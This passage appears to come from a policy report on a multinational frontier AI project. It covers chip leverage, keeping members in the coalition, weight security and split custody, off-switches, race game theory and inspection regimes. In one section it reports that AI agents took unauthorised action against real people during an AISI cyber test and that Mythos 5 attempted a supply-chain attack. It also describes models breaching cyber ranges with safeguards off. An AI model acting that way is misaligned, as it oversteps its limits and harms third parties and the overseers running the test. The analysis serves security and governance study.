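The threat has serious weaknesses. An American ban would stop the next delivery of chips, but if the coalition stopped selling ASML's machines, factories could keep using the ones they have. Refusing to send spare parts and engineers would work faster, but it would hurt the coalition, because TSMC needs those machines to make the chips that the project wants to buy. Withholding memory chips would be a stronger threat, since AI chips cannot work without memory and South Korean companies make most of the kind they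 use. But Leicht thinks South Korea and Japan are unlikely to be reliable members because they depend so much on the United States for security.

A coalition that used this threat to obtain chips would also have less bargaining power left to seek guaranteed access to American models, which might be a cheaper way to get much of the same benefit. Its position would improve as chips arrived, since installed chips would keep working after a ban, though they would fall further behind newer ones each year. It would therefore do best to obtain binding delivery commitments before announcing that it meant to rival OpenAI.

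The project would also need American AI agents, because agents now do much of the coding at leading developers and a new developer would have none of its own. Leicht budgets $3 billion for foreign agents over the first 18 months, but notes that Anthropic already limits how its best models can be used to develop frontier language models. An open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro could fill some of the gap. It would be less capable than the models American researchers use, so the project would probably work more slowly than the companies it was trying to catch up with.

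### How to stop members from leaving

Leicht thinks the most likely founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia, and that Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. The United States would have good reason to approach each of them separately. For example, it might offer Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse. Other countries could contribute money in return for guaranteed access, but they would not have full votes, so that decisions don't become too slow.

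He suggests that members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. Suppose the three founders split $500 billion in proportion to the size of their economies. Canada would owe about $45 billion. If it paid in four equal yearly instalments and left after the first, it would save nearly $34 billion. If it had to pay $30 billion at the start, leaving would save it only $15 billion, and it would also lose its share in the developer. Paying most of the money up front is much safer for the other members, but it makes joining a harder decision, because a government would be binding its successors to a project that might fail.

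Ownership could also give members a reason to stay. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes a shareholder system that would pay dividends from commercial models. Leicht also wants governments to own the company, as the countries behind Airbus once did, and perhaps to sell part of it later. Dividends would be a weak incentive in the early years, when the company would be losing money and an American offer might be most tempting.

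If the coalition used DiLoCo to train its model across several countries, each site would hold a full copy of the model, so a departing member could take the latest weights with it. The other members could limit the damage by placing training sites only in countries that had already paid most of their contribution.

### Whether a fast follower is worth having

Leicht argues against a coalition choosing the easier goal of building a fast follower, which would stay a steady distance behind the frontier at lower cost, whether or not the United States restricts its best models. If it does, the follower cannot see or distil them, and being second is no protection against those who have the best. If it doesn't, countries can buy those models and spend the money on putting AI to use instead.

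Abecassis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for economic reasons. A follower earns less than the leader, so it has less to invest in its next model. Businesses that use the weaker model lose some efficiency, and the government has to keep paying subsidies. If frontier models begin to speed up AI research, the follower will drop further behind each year.

Leicht's dilemma leaves out the case that countries faced in 2026, when access was usually good but a supplier could interrupt it without warning. When Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, a hospital or tax office that could switch to a slightly weaker model would have lost very little. A follower is useful as insurance against such interruptions, even if it is a poor substitute for the frontier in cyber defence.

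Open-weight models already provide much of this insurance at almost no cost, so a domestic follower adds protection mainly if Chinese companies stop publishing their weights or if a government does not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work. Both risks are plausible enough to justify modest support for companies such as Mistral, which could keep a recent model and an experienced team available, but not to justify spending hundreds of billions. Leicht favours encouraging such companies through ordinary economic policy, but objects to a large joint project that settles for second place.

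Leicht and the Oxford group disagree more sharply about partial success. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment would not be entirely wasted if a partnership missed the frontier, because it would still leave behind researchers, data and useful infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project unable to reach the frontier isn't worth starting as an answer to American restrictions. Whether partial success is worthwhile depends heavily on how much is spent. A failed €31.5 billion institute could rent out its chips, as Juijn and colleagues point out, and its safety research might still be valuable. A failed $500 billion project would have spent far more to trail the frontier and used up its members' bargaining power.

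### What middle powers are already building together

Nothing under way in December 2026 approaches the scale Leicht describes. The European Future AI Lab's initial funding, just over €1 billion, would pay for about one month of the cluster Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI. The lab could do good research on this budget, but it would need many times more to train a frontier model.

The European gigafactories are the largest potential source of compute. If each of the seven had the 100,000 chips that the Oxford memo expected, they would have 700,000 in total, a little under a quarter of what Leicht wants. But they would have several owners and many users, and a joint developer would get only part of their time unless governments reserved it in the contracts.

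Project Tapestry has wider membership but few resources so far. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead Meta's AI research, is its chief science adviser, and AI Alliance reports that the Indian developer BharatGen has committed to anchoring the project. The partners plan to train a small base model from scratch by the end of 2026. Under their roadmap, a frontier-scale effort would follow in the summer of 2027 or later, but only if they obtain compute, data and capital that they do not yet have.

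Other projects share particular parts of the work. Taylor and Tan describe how companies and public institutions in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have pooled computers to run Apertus, the Swiss national model. People in many countries can use this open model for free, though the partners share the cost of serving it and did not train it together. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* reports that France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are studying how to train models jointly without moving data across borders. It also describes the Trillion Parameter Consortium, a group of supercomputing centres that develops very large models for science. The consortium could help a coalition gain experience but would not make the coalition independent, because its members include American institutions.

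Some of the strongest potential coalition members are building their own models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the British company Cosine recruited BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others in June 2026 for Lumen Sovereign, a national frontier model that it plans to train on Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Every such project uses chips and engineers that a coalition would need, and ties up large customers whose fees could help pay for a shared model.

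## Keeping a jointly owned model secure

A coalition that trains one model in several countries at once puts a full copy of the weights at every site. Each extra member, site or user spreads access more widely but also gives thieves another way in, and a theft cannot be undone. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance each year of having its copy stolen, a figure assumed here for illustration, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 5 per cent with one site and 37 per cent (1 − 0.95⁹) with nine.

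### What a stolen model could do

The best evidence of what a thief would gain from stealing a model comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a route into it.

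The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted attack route. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

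| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

For the test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it, and no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the result does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. AISI nonetheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do.

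Because AISI ran the test with the safeguards switched off, it is a good guide to the risk from theft, though a poor one to public use. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, and would then have roughly what AISI tested.

A second set of tests found clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' cyber skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the firm's hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

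Keeping a jointly owned model secret preserves its lead for only a limited time. AISI measures a model's cyber skill by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this task length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have beaten that trend. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, the best closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long. That is a considerable lead, but others will catch up within the year unless open developers stop publishing.

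Most attackers may not need frontier models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes their lower cost largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of hosted access, and says none of the weaknesses involved are new. Restricting access to frontier weights would do little to protect a company that has not updated its software. The case for restriction is much stronger for well-defended targets such as power grids and banks, where an attacker has to find a new weakness.

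Giving everyone the same model would not automatically restore the balance between attackers and defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital has to make sure that an automated defence won't shut down its own systems, while a criminal attacking it doesn't have to keep those systems running.

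### What it takes to protect the weights

Most discussion of weight security uses five levels that the American research organisation RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker than the last. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, placing a recruit inside the company and seizing the building with soldiers.

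A developer at the first level can stop amateurs. At the second level, it can stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target, partly by keeping weights on servers rather than laptops. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. It requires the developer to give few people access to the weights, and to make them work through software that is hard to copy from. At the fourth level, a developer can resist the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and at the fifth it can resist those hackers even when its model is their top priority.

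One protection at the fourth level is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines. It works because a model is far larger than the answers it produces. In the earlier example, an administration of 100,000 officials uses Kimi K3.1 Pro, which fills 1,500 gigabytes. If each official receives 10,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the answers total 4 gigabytes a day. At that rate, copying the model would take 375 days. Even if the limit were ten times higher to allow for busy periods, a thief would need more than five weeks, during which guards could notice the theft.

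Training across borders makes this protection harder to use. Even Streaming DiLoCo, which needs much less communication than ordinary training, may use a connection of nearly one gigabit per second between sites. That connection could carry the same 1,500 gigabytes in about three and a half hours. A project could not tightly limit the speed of these links, so it would have to rely on encryption and guard the network equipment at both ends.

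Developers don't publish which level they have reached. *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that some still keep weights on researchers' own machines, which would fall short of RAND's second level. Developers can't yet buy or copy the fifth level. *Securing AI from exfiltration* says the SL5 Task Force is still building prototypes to turn it into a standard companies could adopt. Yet the draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", MacAskill's proposed nine-country project, would require models that nobody can steal even with a state-level cyberattack, so the founders would be promising a level of security that has no established standard.

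### One national developer or nine countries

A project with nine founding governments would have more people to vet and more systems for vetting them. Five of the founders already share intelligence, which should help. But a spy rejected by one country might still get in through another unless the members shared their files. A single vetting office could prevent this if it had the power to reject any government's candidate, however senior.

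Vetting does not remove the insider threat, which RAND's experts agreed was significant. A national developer mainly has to worry about employees who secretly work for a foreign state. In a joint project, some employees would openly represent foreign states, and their own intelligence services might ask them for a copy of the model's weights. RAND also warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power within its borders. A joint project would face this risk in every country where it had a site.

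Suppliers add to the problem. RAND's third level requires a developer to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. If members insist on work for their own companies, as ITER's did, each contract could bring in another set of engineers and software. The project would be safer if it let members compete for work that doesn't require access to the weights, such as power supply and construction outside the secure area.

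Research methods are even harder to protect than weights. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a method can leak in a conversation, on a visible screen or in a conference talk. The loss can be large, because between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute.

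The main defence is compartmentalisation, so that each person learns only what their work requires. This conflicts with a common reason for joining, since governments that pay for a frontier model will want their engineers to learn how to build one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection to involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, perhaps with help from national security agencies. They think most frontier developers might already follow the practices of the lowest levels. A joint project could protect the weights very strongly and give weaker protection to methods that it was willing to share among members.

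Testing partners can be a weak point too. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests in 2026. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says there is more to do. Nine members should not each run their own tests of the most dangerous models, since even a well-resourced government institute can lose control of a model during a test.

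Even so, a single national developer would not necessarily be safer than the joint project. Forethought lists the larger number of actors as a disadvantage compared with an American government project, but expects a monopoly to make the weights easier to protect than they are now. Several companies currently hold models of similar strength, so a thief needs to steal from only the least secure. Replacing them with one well-guarded project could reduce the risk even with nine governments involved, but a joint project that competed with them would add another target.

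### Dividing the key among nine founders

MacAskill would encrypt the model and divide it among the nine founders, so that the project could unlock it only if two-thirds of them agreed. A simple way to do this is to encrypt the weights with one secret key and split the key among the founders. The encrypted file can then be stored in several countries, because it is useless without the key.

The usual method of dividing a key, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, hides it in a curve. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. It gives the first person f(1) = 11, the second f(2) = 15 and the third f(3) = 19, then erases the key. Any two people can draw the line through their points and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because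 a line through a single point can go in any direction.

For six out of nine, the computer uses a curve with five random coefficients:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where K is the key. Each founder receives one point on the curve, from f(1) to f(9). Six points determine the whole curve and therefore K, but five points fit every possible key equally well. (Real systems use the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, which ensures that the shares give no hint of the key's size.)

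To start the model, six of the nine founders must send their shares of the decryption key to a secure machine. The machine reconstructs the key, decrypts the weights, loads them into the chips and erases the key. If four founders refuse, only five shares are available and the model stays locked.

Splitting the key greatly reduces the risk of theft from storage. Suppose again that thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of robbing any one founder. If every founder held the whole key, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 37 per cent. With the key split, the chance that thieves get six of the nine shares is about one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because the risks are not independent. If all nine governments kept their shares in the same brand of secure hardware, one flaw could expose them all.

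Splitting the key also distributes power differently from the votes. The United States has enough votes to block any major decision, but it would hold only one of the nine key shares in a simple six-of-nine split. Six other founders could therefore unlock the model at a data centre outside the country without American consent. Washington would probably object. The project could encrypt the file a second time with a key held only by the United States, but that government could then keep the model locked on its own.

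### The gap when a model is running

Split custody protects a model in storage, but chips ordinarily need the decrypted weights in memory to run it. The weights stay decrypted for months during training, and for as long as the model serves customers. During that time, whoever controls the building could copy them without anyone's share of the key. This gap matters most for the United States, the country split custody is meant to restrain, because it would host half of the project's data centres. The host of any other site could copy the weights too.

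The four founders' power to refuse is also limited. They can stop the project from starting a new model or restarting one after a shutdown, but they cannot lock a model already running.

Confidential computing is the main technical answer. A processor with this feature decrypts data only inside a protected area. It can also produce a signed statement of which software it is running, which is called attestation. The founders would send their shares only to machines with valid statements, and the machines would run only software that all nine had inspected. The host could then supply electricity and replace broken parts without being able to read the weights.

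This hardware exists, but it is not yet mature enough to stop a determined host. RAND included it at the fourth security level in 2024, with the qualification "when available". Nvidia has since sold many chips with the feature, starting with the H100. But in October 2025, American university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, which let them forge the evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. A government that hosts a data centre has physical access, as well as engineers, money and as much time as it likes. Manufacturers may fix particular flaws, but they generally don't promise protection against an owner who can open the machine.

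The American government has a further advantage as host because the companies that design these chips are American. It might order one of them to sign a false statement or build in a backdoor, which the other founders would find hard to detect. They could ask to inspect the designs and to have their own engineers present at every site. For now, human guards from several countries may protect the model better than the chips do, although guards cannot stop an army. MacAskill proposes split custody only "if technically feasible", and it probably isn't yet feasible against the host of a data centre.

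### Shared off-switches

MacAskill's plan would also let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres, as a defence against the United States taking full control of them once the project had built AGI.

The host could easily defeat a switch that relied on a "stop" signal from abroad by cutting the cable. A more reliable design would make the chips stop unless they kept receiving signed approvals from the founders. A broken cable would then halt the model too, so each approval would have to last long enough for engineers to repair it, perhaps several days. During that time the host could copy the weights and move them to other chips. An off-switch therefore depends on the same immature hardware as split custody. It would still slow a host that had no comparable data centre ready, but the United States has many.

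The switch also lets each founder threaten the others. If hospitals and banks in all nine countries relied on the model, a government that was losing a trade dispute could demand concessions by threatening to stop the service, provided it could do so alone. Users outside the project would be worse off than in June 2026, because any of nine governments could cut them off instead of just one. Hackers who broke into one founder's systems could also stop the service.

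Requiring several founders to act together would reduce these dangers. If hackers had a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking into each founder's systems, they would have a 37 per cent chance of controlling at least one switch, but only about one chance in 1,600 of controlling four. However, four leaders might take too long to agree while the host was seizing a data centre.

The project could set different rules for pausing training and for stopping a model in service. Any one founder could pause the training of a new model for two days, which would cost money but not disrupt hospitals that use existing models. Extending the pause, or stopping a model already in service, would require four founders to agree. A limit on how often each founder could order a pause would prevent any one of them from blocking the work indefinitely. The draft treaty attached to MacAskill's plan mentions neither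 off-switches nor split custody, so the founders would have to negotiate these rules from scratch.

### Serving countries outside the project

A joint project could serve other countries in three main ways. One is a sealed local installation, a locked machine or guarded room of machines that runs the project's model inside the user country without letting anyone there copy the weights.

| Way of serving | What can leak | What the user country can lose |
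|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Harmful help to disguised customers, and answers that rivals can use for distillation | The whole service at once, and the privacy of its requests |
| Sealed local installation | The weights, if someone breaks the hardware | New versions, and the service too if the machine needs regular approval |
| Released weights | The whole model, to everyone | New versions only |

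Hosted access protects the weights best, but it doesn't prevent misuse. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a model that anyone could pay to use. The supplier can watch for such customers and block them, but hosted access is risky for a foreign government because the supplier could do the same to it.

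A sealed installation lets the user country's government keep its documents at home, and an order from abroad would not necessarily stop the machine immediately. But it is riskier for the project, since the user country might have unlimited physical access to the hardware. RAND treats protecting a model that runs on another organisation's premises as a separate case. The project could reduce the risk by using its own guards, or by installing such machines only in countries that would lose more from being caught stealing the weights than they would gain from having them. The poorest countries might then qualify most easily, because few of them could use stolen weights to build a rival model. They would need help to pay for the chips and guards.

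The length of each approval determines how the two sides share the remaining risk. If the project renewed an installation's approval every month, for 90 days each time, the country would have at least 60 days to find a replacement after a refusal. A government that had turned hostile could also use those 60 days to keep running the model or try to break the hardware. The project could accept this risk more easily for a model that open-weight developers were about to match, since a leak would give thieves only a few months' advantage.

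## Why rival states race, and what would make them join

A joint project with secure model weights and fair voting rules can still fail if the leading powers stay out. The United States, and to a lesser degree China, can hope to build the best models alone and keep the gains. Whether they race depends largely on what the loser would get and whether it could trust the winner's promise to share them.

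### A small model of the race

Suppose two states compete for a technology worth V, and the winner has to give the loser a share s. The winner keeps (1 − s)V and the loser gets sV, so winning rather than losing is worth (1 − 2s)V. A crash programme costs c and raises a state's chance of winning by Δp. It pays if

Δp × (1 − 2s)V > c

Suppose V is 100, the programme raises a state's chance of winning by 0.2, and it costs 10. With no sharing, the expected gain is 20, so the state races. If the loser gets a quarter of V (s = 0.25), winning is worth only 50 more than losing, and the expected gain falls to 0.2 × 50 = 10, which only covers the cost. If s is any higher, the programme costs more than its expected gain.

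A state that expects to win has good reason to resist such a deal. If the prize is worth 100 and the state has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it expects 90 without sharing. If the winner gives a quarter of the prize to the loser, it expects 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 = 70. The 20 it loses goes to the follower, whose expected gain rises from 10 to 30. Ending the race would save the leader the 10 it would have spent on its own programme, but this covers only half of that loss.

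The danger of racing can make the leader prefer a deal. Suppose that if both states race, their efforts cancel out, but a disaster destroys the prize with probability d. The leader then expects 90(1 − d) − 10 from racing, which is less than the 70 it expects from the deal when d is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. An official who puts the risk at 1 per cent would therefore refuse a deal that an official who puts it at 20 per cent would accept.

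The leader gives up less if the split is fixed in advance. If it gets 85 and the follower 15 no matter who finishes first, neither gains by racing. After paying for their programmes, the leader would have expected 80 from a race and the follower nothing, so both are better off with the split even if racing is perfectly safe. MacAskill's terms for American membership, which give the United States 52 per cent of the project, are a fixed split of this kind. A fixed split works only if the leader keeps to it after winning.

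### When racing is a mistake

Supporters of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects this view, partly because racing makes a rival more likely to race. The table applies the same numbers as before to two evenly matched states that share nothing, and gives one state's expected gain. The result depends heavily on the danger.

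| | Both hold back | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is safe | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Disaster risk of 20 per cent if one races, 25 per cent if both do | 50 | 46 | 24 | 27.5 |

If racing is safe, a state gains 10 by racing whether or not its rival races, but when both race, each gets 40 instead of the 50 it would get if both held back. If racing risks disaster, a state does best to hold back if its rival does and to race only if its rival races, so the obstacle to both holding back is a lack of trust.

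In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against a national crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because the race becomes more dangerous the more a state stands to gain by winning. The usual reason for such a programme is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that a rival who believed this might go to war to prevent it. They add that developers would be under pressure to neglect safety, and that a government with that much power could escape democratic control at home.

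This argument holds only if both governments see the danger. If Beijing thought racing was safe, it would race whatever Washington did, and Washington's best response would be to race too.

### How sharing, numbers and secrecy affect the danger

The best-known formal model of an AI race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precautions. A quantity called enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If nobody knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is

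1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en.

Sharing the prize reduces enmity. If the loser gets s and the winner 1 − s, then e = (1 − 2s)/(1 − s). With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Loser's share | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| A quarter | 25% | 60% | 52% |
| A third | 0% | 56% | 42% |

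A third team would raise the figure in the top left corner from 50 to 67 per cent. A joint project could therefore help both by merging teams and by giving each a stake in the others' success. Armstrong and colleagues mention joint projects as a way to reduce enmity.

Their finding that knowing more makes the race more dangerous weakens the case for inspections, but later work suggests that the finding does not hold in general. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so that the better performer does not always win. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut back sharply on safety. Overall, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, unless a small lead is almost sure to decide the race.

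Secrecy can also keep a state racing against a rival that has hardly started. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American atomic bomb, which owed much to fear of a German one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continually. They always race when the risk of disaster is low and always hold back when it is high, and in between either can happen. Hiding capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain. The 2013 result differs, probably because its teams choose their precautions only once, whereas a firm that can watch its rival can hold back for as long as the rival does. Governments also deal with each other over many years, so the newer model is the better guide to whether inspections would help.

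People behave much as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A leader that leaves its rival no prospect of a share may therefore increase the danger to itself.

### The case for a democratic lead

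Many people in American AI policy think a lead held by democracies is safer than a project shared with China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a version of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposing that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage and then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Elections, courts and a free press can restrain a democratic government that misuses AI. A shared project would teach its methods to an authoritarian member, which could then leave and use them on its own.

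A lead also gives a state time for safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader six months ahead of a follower that makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn and takes twelve months to catch up. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a full-speed race, but 29 per cent if the leader spends those twelve months on safety research. Both figures assume that a single unrestrained developer carries a 75 per cent risk and that the danger ends when the leader finishes. If the follower carries on, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent even with the pause.

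A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down, and no current American policy requires that. In September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

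The argument for a democratic lead is strongest against a project that includes China from the start. It is much weaker against a project among allies, which would itself give democracies a lead. Democracy at home also does not guarantee fair treatment abroad. Allied users, for example, had no vote on the June 2026 suspension.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to stop a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage a state that bids for AI dominance. This could begin with spying and covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. To make the threat more stable, they want governments to be clear about how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

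In the small model, a chance q of successful sabotage cuts the expected gain from a crash programme to 0.2 × (1 − q) × 100. If q is above a half, the programme isn't worth running, even if the winner shares nothing.

Sabotage would probably not be so reliable. The rival has to find the programme and judge how close it is to success. Methods such as DiLoCo could let training continue after an attack on one of several sites. A failed attack might lead to a stronger one, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Experts differ greatly on how likely preventive attacks are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which surveys ways to make such attacks less likely, places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

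Deterrence also gives countries without frontier models no new access to them. These countries could even lose the access they have, because an attack on a data centre could cut off its foreign users.

### Why a promise may not survive victory

A state leading the race has good reason to promise others a share, since the promise may persuade them to stop competing or to hand over chips and money. Once it has the technology, it no longer needs them and has little reason to keep its promise. Followers can foresee this commitment problem, so a promise that won't bind the leader after it wins doesn't stop the race now. The Baruch Plan faced the same doubt about whether the leader would keep its word.

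Patell and Guest study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two difficulties that apply equally to a promise to share. One is that a penalty large enough today may be too small later. In the small model, a winner that owes 25 will hand it over if the penalty for breaking its word is 30. If the prize turns out to be worth 1,000, the winner owes 250, and a penalty of 30 no longer deters it from breaking its word. The other is that governments change, so a president who sincerely promises to share may be succeeded by one who won't.

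A state can't prove its good faith by spending money. One that intends to break its promise will spend just as much, because it has even more to gain if its rivals relax.

### What could make the promise binding

Equity given out early avoids the problem of a fixed penalty, because its value grows with the company's. But foreign shareholders depend on the courts of the company's home country, whose government could tax away the profits or forbid the company to serve foreigners. If the United States and China each owned part of the other's developers, each could retaliate against a seizure, though this protection would weaken once one side's companies were worth far more than the other's.

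Suppliers could also hold back chips. If a leader's compute doubles every year, next year's deliveries equal everything it has already installed, so the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea together could threaten it with a serious loss. The threat lasts only as long as the leader needs these suppliers. Patell and Guest suggest a variant in which the United States keeps many of its own chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A government with powerful AI might take the chips back by force, but only if it acted before the host could destroy them. Patell and Guest accept that this is far outside normal policy and that the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today.

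Joint control of a model's weights helps most if partners hold a copy they can run, because they can then keep using the model after the leader withdraws. A share of a decryption key only lets a partner stop the model from being started, and neither arrangement gives partners the leader's next model.

Knowledge may be the best thing to share, as Stafford and Trager explain in *The IAEA Solution*. In their model, the follower gives up one dangerous line of research, and in return the leader passes on other discoveries. Regular payments would work less well because the follower would fall further behind while it was being paid, until the leader could safely stop paying. A single large payment would also work less well, since the follower could take it and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

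When the reward for being first is high, this bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is moderate. A leader far ahead has little to fear from the follower, and a follower close behind may prefer to keep trying to win. The bargain also creates a security risk, because any discovery the leader shares could help a rival that later cheats. Forethought suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encouraging the rest. Each side would then give up less, if developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the others.

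### How inspectors could check compliance

Any limit on development needs a way to check compliance. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as Gan describes it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each country would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

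Counting chips is the natural place to begin because few factories make them. New chips are much easier to track than those already sold. The gap between Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the compute smuggled into China is more than three-quarters of what OpenAI was using in December 2025, so a large secret programme could fit within it.

Inspectors could then visit data centres and check the chips against the declaration. The largest sites are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, but to tell whether a site is serving customers or training a new model, inspectors need records of how the chips are used.

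Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^27 operations, and an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach the limit, which makes it a minor worry. But if better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given capability every eight months, two years later the same site could train an equally capable model in about a year. The limit would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Training across several sites would make their task even harder.

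Checks of this kind have worked in other fields. Gan cites the American and Soviet limits on nuclear arms and the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For frontier AI, no method appears to have passed a public test between rivals. Patell and Guest describe the technology for verifying what an AI system can do as relatively new, and think that ruling out secret systems might require fairly intrusive tracking of compute. Chips that enforce limits themselves may need several more years of development. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends starting with simpler steps, such as sharing the locations of major data centres and what unreleased models can do.

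### How long a pause could hold

Inspectors don't need to catch every violation. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to a pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. With a chance q that inspectors catch a cheat in time, cheating doesn't pay if

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

which means that q must be at least 32 per cent.

The difficulty grows with time, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that cheated on the first day would need twelve months to overtake the leader, but one that started cheating after two years would need less than six. Inspectors would have less time to catch it, so they would have to inspect more intensively. After 18.9 months, inspection costs more than either country gains from the pause.

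| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| It takes two months to restart after a violation | 10.9 |
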